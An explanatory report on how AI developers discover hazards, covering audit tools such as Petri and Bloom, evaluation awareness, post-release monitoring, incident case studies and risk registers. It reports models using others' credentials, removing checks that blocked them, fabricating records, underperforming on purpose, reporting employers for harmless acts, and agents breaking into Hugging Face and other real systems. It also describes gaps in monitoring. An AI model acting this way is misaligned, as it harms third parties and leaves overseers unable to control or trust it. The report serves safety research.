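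Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial on 14 target models with 111 seed instructions. To limit bias, five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 2,775 scores for each target. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. The judge scores each transcript on 36 dimensions. Most are specific, such as deceiving the user, but "needs attention" covers anything odd. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which situations people chose to write.

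In several unrelated scenarios in the trial, models with broad permissions tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. To follow this up, the researchers read transcripts from one model, guessed at four factors that might influence the behaviour, and varied them one at a time. They found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

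However, a striking transcript is only a reason to investigate further. Before changing its view of the risk, Anthropic considers whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit.

Petri's auditor works from a list of scenarios given to it. Anthropic found current models weak at inventing scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on one that a person has written. The auditor can therefore explore freely within each scenario, but the list limits which scenarios it explores. Anthropic's team reports spending most of its seed-writing time on brainstorming, so human imagination limits this search too, as it does a search that starts from harms.

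Researchers use Bloom, a companion tool, once they know which behaviour they are looking for. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. One agent studies a description of the behaviour, another invents scenarios likely to bring it out, a third runs them on the target model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The team measured four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction, in 16 models, and needed only a few days to build all four tests.

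They also tested whether Bloom detects behaviours known to be present. They gave models secret instructions to adopt ten quirks and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with those of human readers. Results depended on which model ran the scenarios. For one quirk, becoming steadily more peppy, the gap between the instructed and ordinary models was about one point when GPT-5 ran the scenarios and about six points when other models did.

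Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 seed instructions to Petri, for a total of 181, covering situations such as collusion between several AI agents. Petri 3.0 included Bloom and let users adjust the auditor and target separately. Anthropic released it in May 2026 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation organisation, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

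OpenAI gives its own auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. These behaviours are easy to recognise as misconduct, so they test an auditor less than hazards with no obvious signs would.

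### Testing for what nobody has named

A simple argument suggests that such hazards are out of reach:

1. A test needs a criterion, which describes what would count as finding the thing.
2. To write a criterion for a danger, someone has to be able to describe the danger.
3. Nobody can describe a danger that nobody has thought of.
4. Therefore nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

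If the argument is sound, developers can learn nothing from clean test results about hazards that aren't on the list, however many tests of the same kind they run.

Supporters of open-ended testing can argue that the criterion may describe a surprise rather than a danger, such as a task the model solved when everyone expected it to fail, or a transcript that a judge marks as needing attention. Testers record the surprise first and decide afterwards whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's researchers did roughly this with the models that reported their employers. If someone later identifies a new danger, the developer can also search the old transcripts for it.

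This helps, but somebody still has to recognise the danger. Automated Capability Discovery would probably classify the imitation of a hospital director as creative writing and mark it as a success. The reader has to know that the hospital releases payments on the basis of one e-mail, because that fact isn't in the transcript. A reader who doesn't know it will move on to the next result.

Automated Capability Discovery might not show a reader a small improvement in writing skill, even if that improvement is what makes a fraud work. Its filter compares each task with other tasks, so it selects for variety rather than danger. People also expect a new model to write well, so a slight improvement over the last model doesn't surprise anyone.

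The automated judge is also less reliable on very difficult tasks, where new abilities are most likely to appear. It agreed least with people on these tasks. If a model found a real flaw in a widely used cipher, a judge that couldn't follow the mathematics would have trouble telling the discovery from a confident mistake.

Testers can come across a hazard nobody has named and recognise it later, but they can't design a test whose clean result would rule such hazards out. Developers can improve their chances of recognising one by showing surprising results to people who know how hospitals, banks and power grids work, including the analysts who start from possible harms, because an AI researcher reviewing the results alone will miss things.

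### What it means to find nothing

Even for a behaviour that testers would recognise on sight, a search that finds nothing only puts an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs. If a model behaves dangerously in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent probes all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

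If 10,000 probes find nothing, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the search would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the search can't show that. At the bound, 100 million similar uses would include about 30,000 occurrences. Testers would need 300 million probes without a finding to reduce that to one expected occurrence.

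Probes are rarely independent. Bloom has a setting that builds 50 conversations from ten scenarios and four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues found that when a scenario fails to bring out a behaviour, its variations usually fail too. If they always did, the 50 conversations would provide only as much evidence as ten, and if the behaviour never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be about 26% instead of 6%. An imperfect judge raises the bound further, doubling it if the judge misses half of all occurrences.

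The bound applies only to situations similar to those tested. Petri's situations are meant to elicit dangerous behaviour, so such behaviour may be more common in them than in everyday use. If so, finding none is more reassuring than the bound alone would be. But customers also do things that no tester thought of, and the bound doesn't apply to those.

The calculation suits propensities, which show up in some share of uses, but it is a poor guide to capabilities. A fraudster who has learned how to set up the model can use a capability every time, and if the testers' elicitation was weak, all 10,000 probes may have missed it for that reason.

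### When the model recognises the test

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, from clues such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools. A new generation may therefore recognize a test that the previous one did not. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

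In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Infobae reports that in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings, success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

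Models' success seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts and found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions. They matched tests to real cases only approximately, and their sample of six models was small.

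A smaller experiment appears at first to show the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The two results may be compatible, since a line about measuring behaviour also strongly hints at the purpose of the test.

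Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, is the more worrying possibility for a hazard search. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may do this on a person's instructions or by their own choice, for instance to improve their chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic also thinks it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Automated exploration could be especially vulnerable when the same model proposes the tasks and is tested on them, because a model hiding a capability could avoid proposing tasks that would reveal it.

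Developers can look for signs of sandbagging in test transcripts. According to the online summary *Sandbagging*, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 test transcripts from versions of Claude Mythos Preview for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort. This method works only if sandbagging leaves visible traces in the transcripts.

More realistic tests are the other main remedy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite of any that seem implausible. Together with more carefully written situations, this reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the researchers had made the temptations less obvious by placing them later and among ordinary material, and some models missed them. A model that overlooks an opportunity to misbehave gets the same good score as one that turns it down.

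An add-on called Dish audits the model inside the software that customers use, with that software's actual instructions and tools. Meridian Labs explains that this leaves fewer invented details for the model to notice.

Outside reviewers still have doubts about how much such audits catch. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with much of it but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic plans to keep gathering evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, including by monitoring models in use.

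## Finding hazards by watching use and incidents

Developers can also look for hazards in what a model does during real work, where there is no test for it to detect. This includes customers' use of the model after release and earlier use by the company's own staff and automated systems.

Some hazards become visible only once a model is in use. Customers connect it to tools and records that its developer has never seen, and there are so many more uses than tests that rare behaviour starts to appear. Many copies working at once can also produce effects that no test of a single copy would reveal. In the hospital fraud, testers could learn that the model imitates people well, but not that forty accounts would later ask it for payment orders in the style of hospital directors.

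### Signals, near misses and incidents

Those forty accounts are a hazard signal, an observation suggesting that a model could contribute to harm in a way the developer's latest assessment doesn't cover. Unlike a near miss or an incident, a signal doesn't require anyone to have been in danger. The *Code of Practice*'s reporting duties apply to serious incidents, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

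Developers can learn from signals without waiting for an incident, but most signals come to nothing, so staff can get used to setting them aside. The Code notes that the information leading up to an incident is often scattered and may disappear before the company learns of the harm. Signatories therefore commit to tracking this information before anything serious happens.

### What each channel can see

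Measure 3.5 of the Code requires "post-market monitoring" and lists eleven example methods, from user feedback to searches of public forums. Signatories must consider these methods but needn't use them all. Unless a model counts as similarly safe, they must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Monitoring begins only when a model goes on the market, so it doesn't cover research models that never leave the company. The duty to track serious incidents applies throughout a model's life.

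Analysing conversations gives the broadest view. Reading them individually would be slow and would invade customers' privacy, so developers have models summarise and group them. In Anthropic's system, Clio, a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. Another model writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups that are too small, checks the descriptions for personal information, and arranges the remaining groups from broad topics to narrow ones. An analyst could then find a group such as "payment requests in an executive's style" without searching for fraud or seeing the original conversations.

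Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it also hides a lone user with a very dangerous project. Summaries can also mislead, because they describe what users claim to want, and an attacker can split a project into requests that each look harmless. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers now pay for a service that keeps none.

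Threat-intelligence teams start with suspicious users. They link accounts, work out what the people behind them were trying to do, and publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. According to WDBO, the users ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, and some attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. Such cases help developers write better threat models by showing how real attackers work. But they include only people the company caught, and the company can no longer observe an attacker who switches to a rival's model.

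A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws that meet published rules. It attracts skilled people whom the developer could not hire, but they look for whatever earns a reward. If the rules cover only ways to bypass a safeguard, nobody gets paid for reporting that the model can convincingly impersonate a hospital director. Someone who finds a flaw may also earn more by exploiting it than by reporting it.

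Users and staff can report things that no automated system is set up to detect. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

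Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists informal monitoring during ordinary internal use as one safeguard. But staff notice visible damage more easily than quiet misbehaviour. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, which people discovered only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitor was recording the agent.

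Incident databases let developers learn from one another's failures. The AI Incident Database groups twelve reports about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face under one entry, so heavy news coverage doesn't inflate the number of incidents. It dates the incident to 11 July 2026, when agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Signs had appeared inside OpenAI in May, but a public database can't include those until the company discloses them.

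Most of these channels work poorly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People run these models on their own computers, so the developer has no conversations to analyse and no accounts to investigate or close. It can still search public forums, software repositories and known malware, or rely on reports from victims and researchers, but victims often can't identify the model. When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it hadn't determined which model the attacker used, or even whether it was open-weight, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI had records that could show which model it was, but no developer would have had such records if the attacker had been running a downloaded model.

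### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, were trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report show that people at the company had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
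|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Unusual network activity from a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages | Staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
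| 5 July | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which then failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an autonomous AI system | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |
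| 20 July | Both companies | Their investigations had turned up the same stolen credentials | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |

The June alert shows that detection isn't enough. The tool detected the activity and staff correctly traced it to agents in a test, but they let the test continue. OpenAI's explanation is that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can take several specialist teams.

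Hugging Face had the opposite problem, since it could see the harm but not its source. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that the company then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI reported credentials it had found among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

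Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used this monitoring in much of its other work but not in these tests, and now requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June test was allowed to continue because of uncertainty that would be a reason to stop it under this rule.

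OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But after studying this incident, its researchers made the monitor better at detecting these behaviours, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different incident.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure also alerted its competitors to a possible hazard. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review two days later, on 23 July, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had found six runs, from three separate incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

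The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did have access, and they mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. When there was evidence that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and warns that three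 uncontrolled cases aren't enough to show that newer models behave better.

Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring or a more thorough transcript review could have revealed the problem sooner. US Representative Greg Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't answered. Anthropic has since promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and to check its vendors more rigorously. In the following weeks, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

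### From one event to a general finding

Under Measure 9.1 of the *Code of Practice*, signatories should consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 when tracking serious incidents. They must also review sources such as police reports, the news, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report problems. Measure 9.2 lists what to record about each incident, including its dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response.

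The record must also contain a root-cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Signatories add any patterns from their monitoring that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. They must also record what they don't yet know.

To turn one incident into a general finding, investigators have to separate the causes specific to it from those that could cause incidents elsewhere. At OpenAI, some of the causes were flaws in one piece of software. Fixing those flaws would close that route, but it would not explain why the agents had looked for it.

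OpenAI found that the test itself was part of the explanation. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Some of that imbalance is expected, because an agent that solves its task has no reason to ask for help. But OpenAI also found that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on tasks that seemed impossible.

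Earlier signs suggest that this wasn't specific to hacking tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May one agent tried to get around its restrictions because it couldn't open the documents it needed for a spreadsheet, and another left a note asking other agents for a missing protein file. A more general hypothesis is that agents may exceed their permissions when they can't finish a task and have no accepted way to give up. The same could happen with an agent in an accounts office that can't find an invoice.

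Developers can test such a hypothesis on other models and in other settings. OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises computer systems during the hacking test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but at rates the company found concerning.

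### The missing classifiers

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that check conversations for signs of misuse, to block help with biological weapons. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026 these classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to figures from the report cited by The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concluded that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

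A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing the classifiers would have flagged reached a reviewer.

Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and then searched the old conversations for misuse. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

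Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Checking a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag would help to estimate this. Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because it had left the feedback platforms out of that assessment. It now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist elsewhere.

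A classifier that has been switched off produces the same empty log as one that has found nothing. Developers can tell the two cases apart by regularly sending test messages that a working classifier should flag, and investigating if no alert arrives. They can also compare the number of conversations on each platform with the number the classifier has checked. On the feedback platforms, that comparison would have shown millions of conversations and no checks. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

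Outsiders can also look for weaknesses. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Even a working monitor may check very little of the traffic. The same commentary reports that Anthropic's monitors check every exchange in some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% in others. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk, including one in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor checked 0.2% of exchanges at random, it would have only an 18% chance of checking any of 100 harmful ones. The chance would reach 95% only if there were about 1,500 harmful exchanges, and the monitor would still have to detect the harm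 in those it checked.

### Finding out too late

The obvious objection to this approach is that it finds a hazard only after people have been exposed to it. A bank can survive learning about a new kind of fraud from its first victims, but developers should find out whether a model helps people build biological weapons before anyone uses it for an attack.

Defenders reply that developers can limit exposure by using a model internally first and then releasing it in stages. The *Code of Practice* lists staged access among its example safeguards. A developer might start with vetted users, admit more as monitoring results come in, and hold back the model's parameters at first. Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos 5 to invited participants in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, after tests showed a large advance in the model's hacking ability. The general public got Fable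 5, which has the same parameters but broader safeguards.

Staged release is better at revealing accidents and misbehaviour by the model than misuse, because vetting is meant to keep out the people most likely to misuse the model. A fraudster who wants to imitate hospital directors will probably get access only at the last stage. For an open-weight model, that stage is also irreversible, because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies.

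Internal use limits exposure only if the model stays contained. In the July cases, developers were running tests with fewer safeguards than their customers get, and the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part. But early signs can give developers time to act. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face.

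## Keeping a register of hazards

Workshops, tests and monitoring all produce findings that somebody has to track. Many industries do this with a risk register, a maintained list with one entry for each hazard. Each entry has an owner and a date for its next review, so a finding is less likely to be forgotten when the person who made it moves to another project.

Suppose the bank's fraud investigator reports that the new model can pass for her manager in writing. The developer opens an entry and describes the hazard in testable terms: the model can write convincingly in a stranger's style after reading a few of their e-mails. The threat model explains how this could lead to harm, in this case when a clerk pays a forged payment order. The evidence field lists what the developer knows so far, with dates and model versions, because a test of last spring's model is weak evidence about this autumn's.

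The owner is the one person who has to act when the evidence changes. That person needs an indicator they can measure repeatedly, such as how often accounts staff mistake a forged letter for a real one. The threshold is the indicator value at which the company has promised to act. The status field shows how far the work has got, for instance whether anyone has confirmed the finding. The next review can be a date or an event, such as the launch of a new model.

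Blank fields are useful too. If nobody knows how to measure a hazard, its entry lists an owner but no indicator, and the owner is responsible for finding one.

### Taxonomies, frameworks and scoreboards

Several public documents look like registers but serve other purposes. The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT maintain, is a taxonomy that sorts risks by domain and by cause, including whether a person or an AI system causes the harm and whether the harm is intentional. Analysts can use it to check for risks they have missed. But it covers AI risks in general, so it doesn't record how a particular company's newest model performs or who at that company is investigating it.

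A safety framework sets a company's rules for a few very severe risks, and changing it is a formal process. At Anthropic, for example, the Board has to approve every new version. But developers have to update a hazard register on the day somebody finds a new hazard.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in early December 2026, is a public scoreboard that had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models at launch. In its results, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for agents running Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the scores more useful as evidence in a developer's register. But the tracker is organised by model and by test, so it can't record a hazard that has no benchmark, and nobody is obliged to act on a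 bad score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which scores companies, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing OpenAI's broader set of tests and its work with outside testers.

### What is public about developers' own registers

AI developers have published very little about their registers of hazards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions "internal risk taxonomies" in passing. xAI (2026) says it designates risk owners and has written scenarios covering the causes, potential harms and mitigations of its most significant risks. Those are most of the fields of a register, but xAI has not published the scenarios or the owners' names. OpenAI's staff compile a report on each new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders.

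Anthropic's Risk Reports probably come closest to a public register. The company has promised to publish its evidence, mitigations and view of the remaining risk for each threat model, along with its criteria for choosing which threat models to assess. It has not promised to name an owner or a review date for each threat model.

Outsiders can therefore compare little beyond the categories that companies choose to publish. They can't see how many candidate hazards a company is still investigating, or which ones it considered and rejected.

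### The public lists at the end of 2026

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks with the EU Code. It covered eight companies, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a framework. Of the other five, all but OpenAI have since replaced the version it used. OpenAI still has its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, but in May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU. Microsoft, which the comparison left out, published its own new *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026, with thresholds for advanced autonomy and loss of control, among others.

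| List | Areas covered | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tracked: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological | High and Critical, for tracked areas only |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers each, except manipulation, which has none |
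| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment | Critical levels for severe harm; tracked levels, in two areas, for significant harm |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | One threshold each |
| Meta, April 2026 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Moderate or lower, high, critical |
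| xAI, June 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Refers to risk tiers without setting them out |

OpenAI has the most explicit entry test. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: analysts can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
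- Severe: the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework as an influence, and Meta's four criteria are nearly the same as OpenAI's. Meta has no separate test for measurability, but its simulation requirement serves a similar purpose.

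Google DeepMind has no such checklist. Its analysts study the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and set each critical level at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. The company says it chose its areas on the basis of early research. In April 2026 it added the lower, "tracked" levels. A model reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

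Anthropic's policy doesn't aim to be comprehensive, and the company uses other documents where the law requires more. The most surprising gap is cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 because of the model's hacking ability, and in June 2026 it proposed a law that would require developers to test for offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). A hazard's absence from a public list is therefore poor evidence that the company ignores it.

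The EU Code, by contrast, fixes four of the risks in advance. Under Measure 4.1, signatories also set risk tiers to help decide which risks are acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that companies can adapt, defines each tier by what the model can do and lists the mitigations that the tier requires.

### A hard case: persuasion

Companies differ considerably on whether persuasive ability belongs on a list of severe hazards. A model that argues well can help a doctor persuade a patient to take a medicine, but it can also help someone mislead voters.

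OpenAI tracked persuasion under its framework until April 2025, then removed it, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. That definition is based on deaths and financial damage. A campaign of lies that swings an election may kill nobody, and its effects would be hard to value in dollars. OpenAI also argued that many of the remedies have to come from society at large. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations, but outside the framework.

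In 2025, Anthropic had no threshold for persuasion because the risk was not well enough understood. Its 2026 policy still has none, and the policy's stated scope is now the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company hasn't explained whether it left persuasion out because of that scope or because the risk is still too poorly understood.

Meta doesn't explain its omission either, but its fourth criterion would explain it. Under that criterion, other teams handle harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy, and a slow shift in public opinion fits both descriptions. Meta does track persuasion in long scams, which depend on winning a victim's trust, but not in propaganda.

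Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of hazards in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company says that the research is young and the level is exploratory, and that both may change substantially. Anthropic had considered the same research and decided to wait, so the two companies disagree mostly about whether a provisional entry is better than none.

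One argument for provisional entries is that they give researchers a reason to build the missing test. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described such a test for manipulation. Researchers recruit volunteers and record their attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups that a model tries to steer, explicitly in one and non-explicitly in the other. Afterwards, the researchers measure the volunteers' attitudes again, observe what they do, and debrief them. The method covers both how well a model manipulates people and how likely it is to try. It can't show what would happen in a real election, where people hear from many sides, but it weakens the claim that nobody can measure the hazard.

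The EU Code settles the question by naming harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. xAI (2025) covered two categories, malicious use and loss of control. The June 2026 version lists the Code's four risks, cites the Code as its source, and defines manipulation in the same words as Google DeepMind. However, its section on risks explains how xAI addresses the other three but not how it addresses manipulation.

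OpenAI's second framework brought persuasion back in much the same way, thirteen months after the first one dropped it. Legal definitions of severe harm apply in the second framework, and they include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. These thresholds are far below OpenAI's own. OpenAI has three tiers for each of the other risks, but for manipulation it writes only a paragraph, explaining that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing before it. That may well be right, since an influence operation depends on many accounts working together, which no test of a single conversation would show. But a company that relies on monitoring needs to decide how much manipulation would make it act, and OpenAI has not published such a figure.

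### An illustrative entry

Developers can add a hazard like this to a register without first deciding whether it is severe enough for a framework. The details and figures in the following entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | In a long conversation, the model changes people's views on a public vote more than ordinary campaign material does |
| Threat model | An influence operation runs thousands of accounts that talk privately to undecided voters in the last weeks before a close vote. Opponents never see the false claims and so can't answer them |
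| Evidence | October 2026: in a trial with 1,200 volunteers, the model moved opinions 1.5 times as far as a leaflet did. No known use in a real campaign |
| Owner | Head of the team that investigates influence operations |
| Indicators | The model's effect divided by the leaflet's; the number of coordinated persuasion campaigns found on the platform each month |
| Thresholds | A ratio of 2, or three campaigns in a month |
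| Status | Confirmed in one trial, below both thresholds, severity disputed |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or the release of any model that remembers users between conversations, if that comes first |

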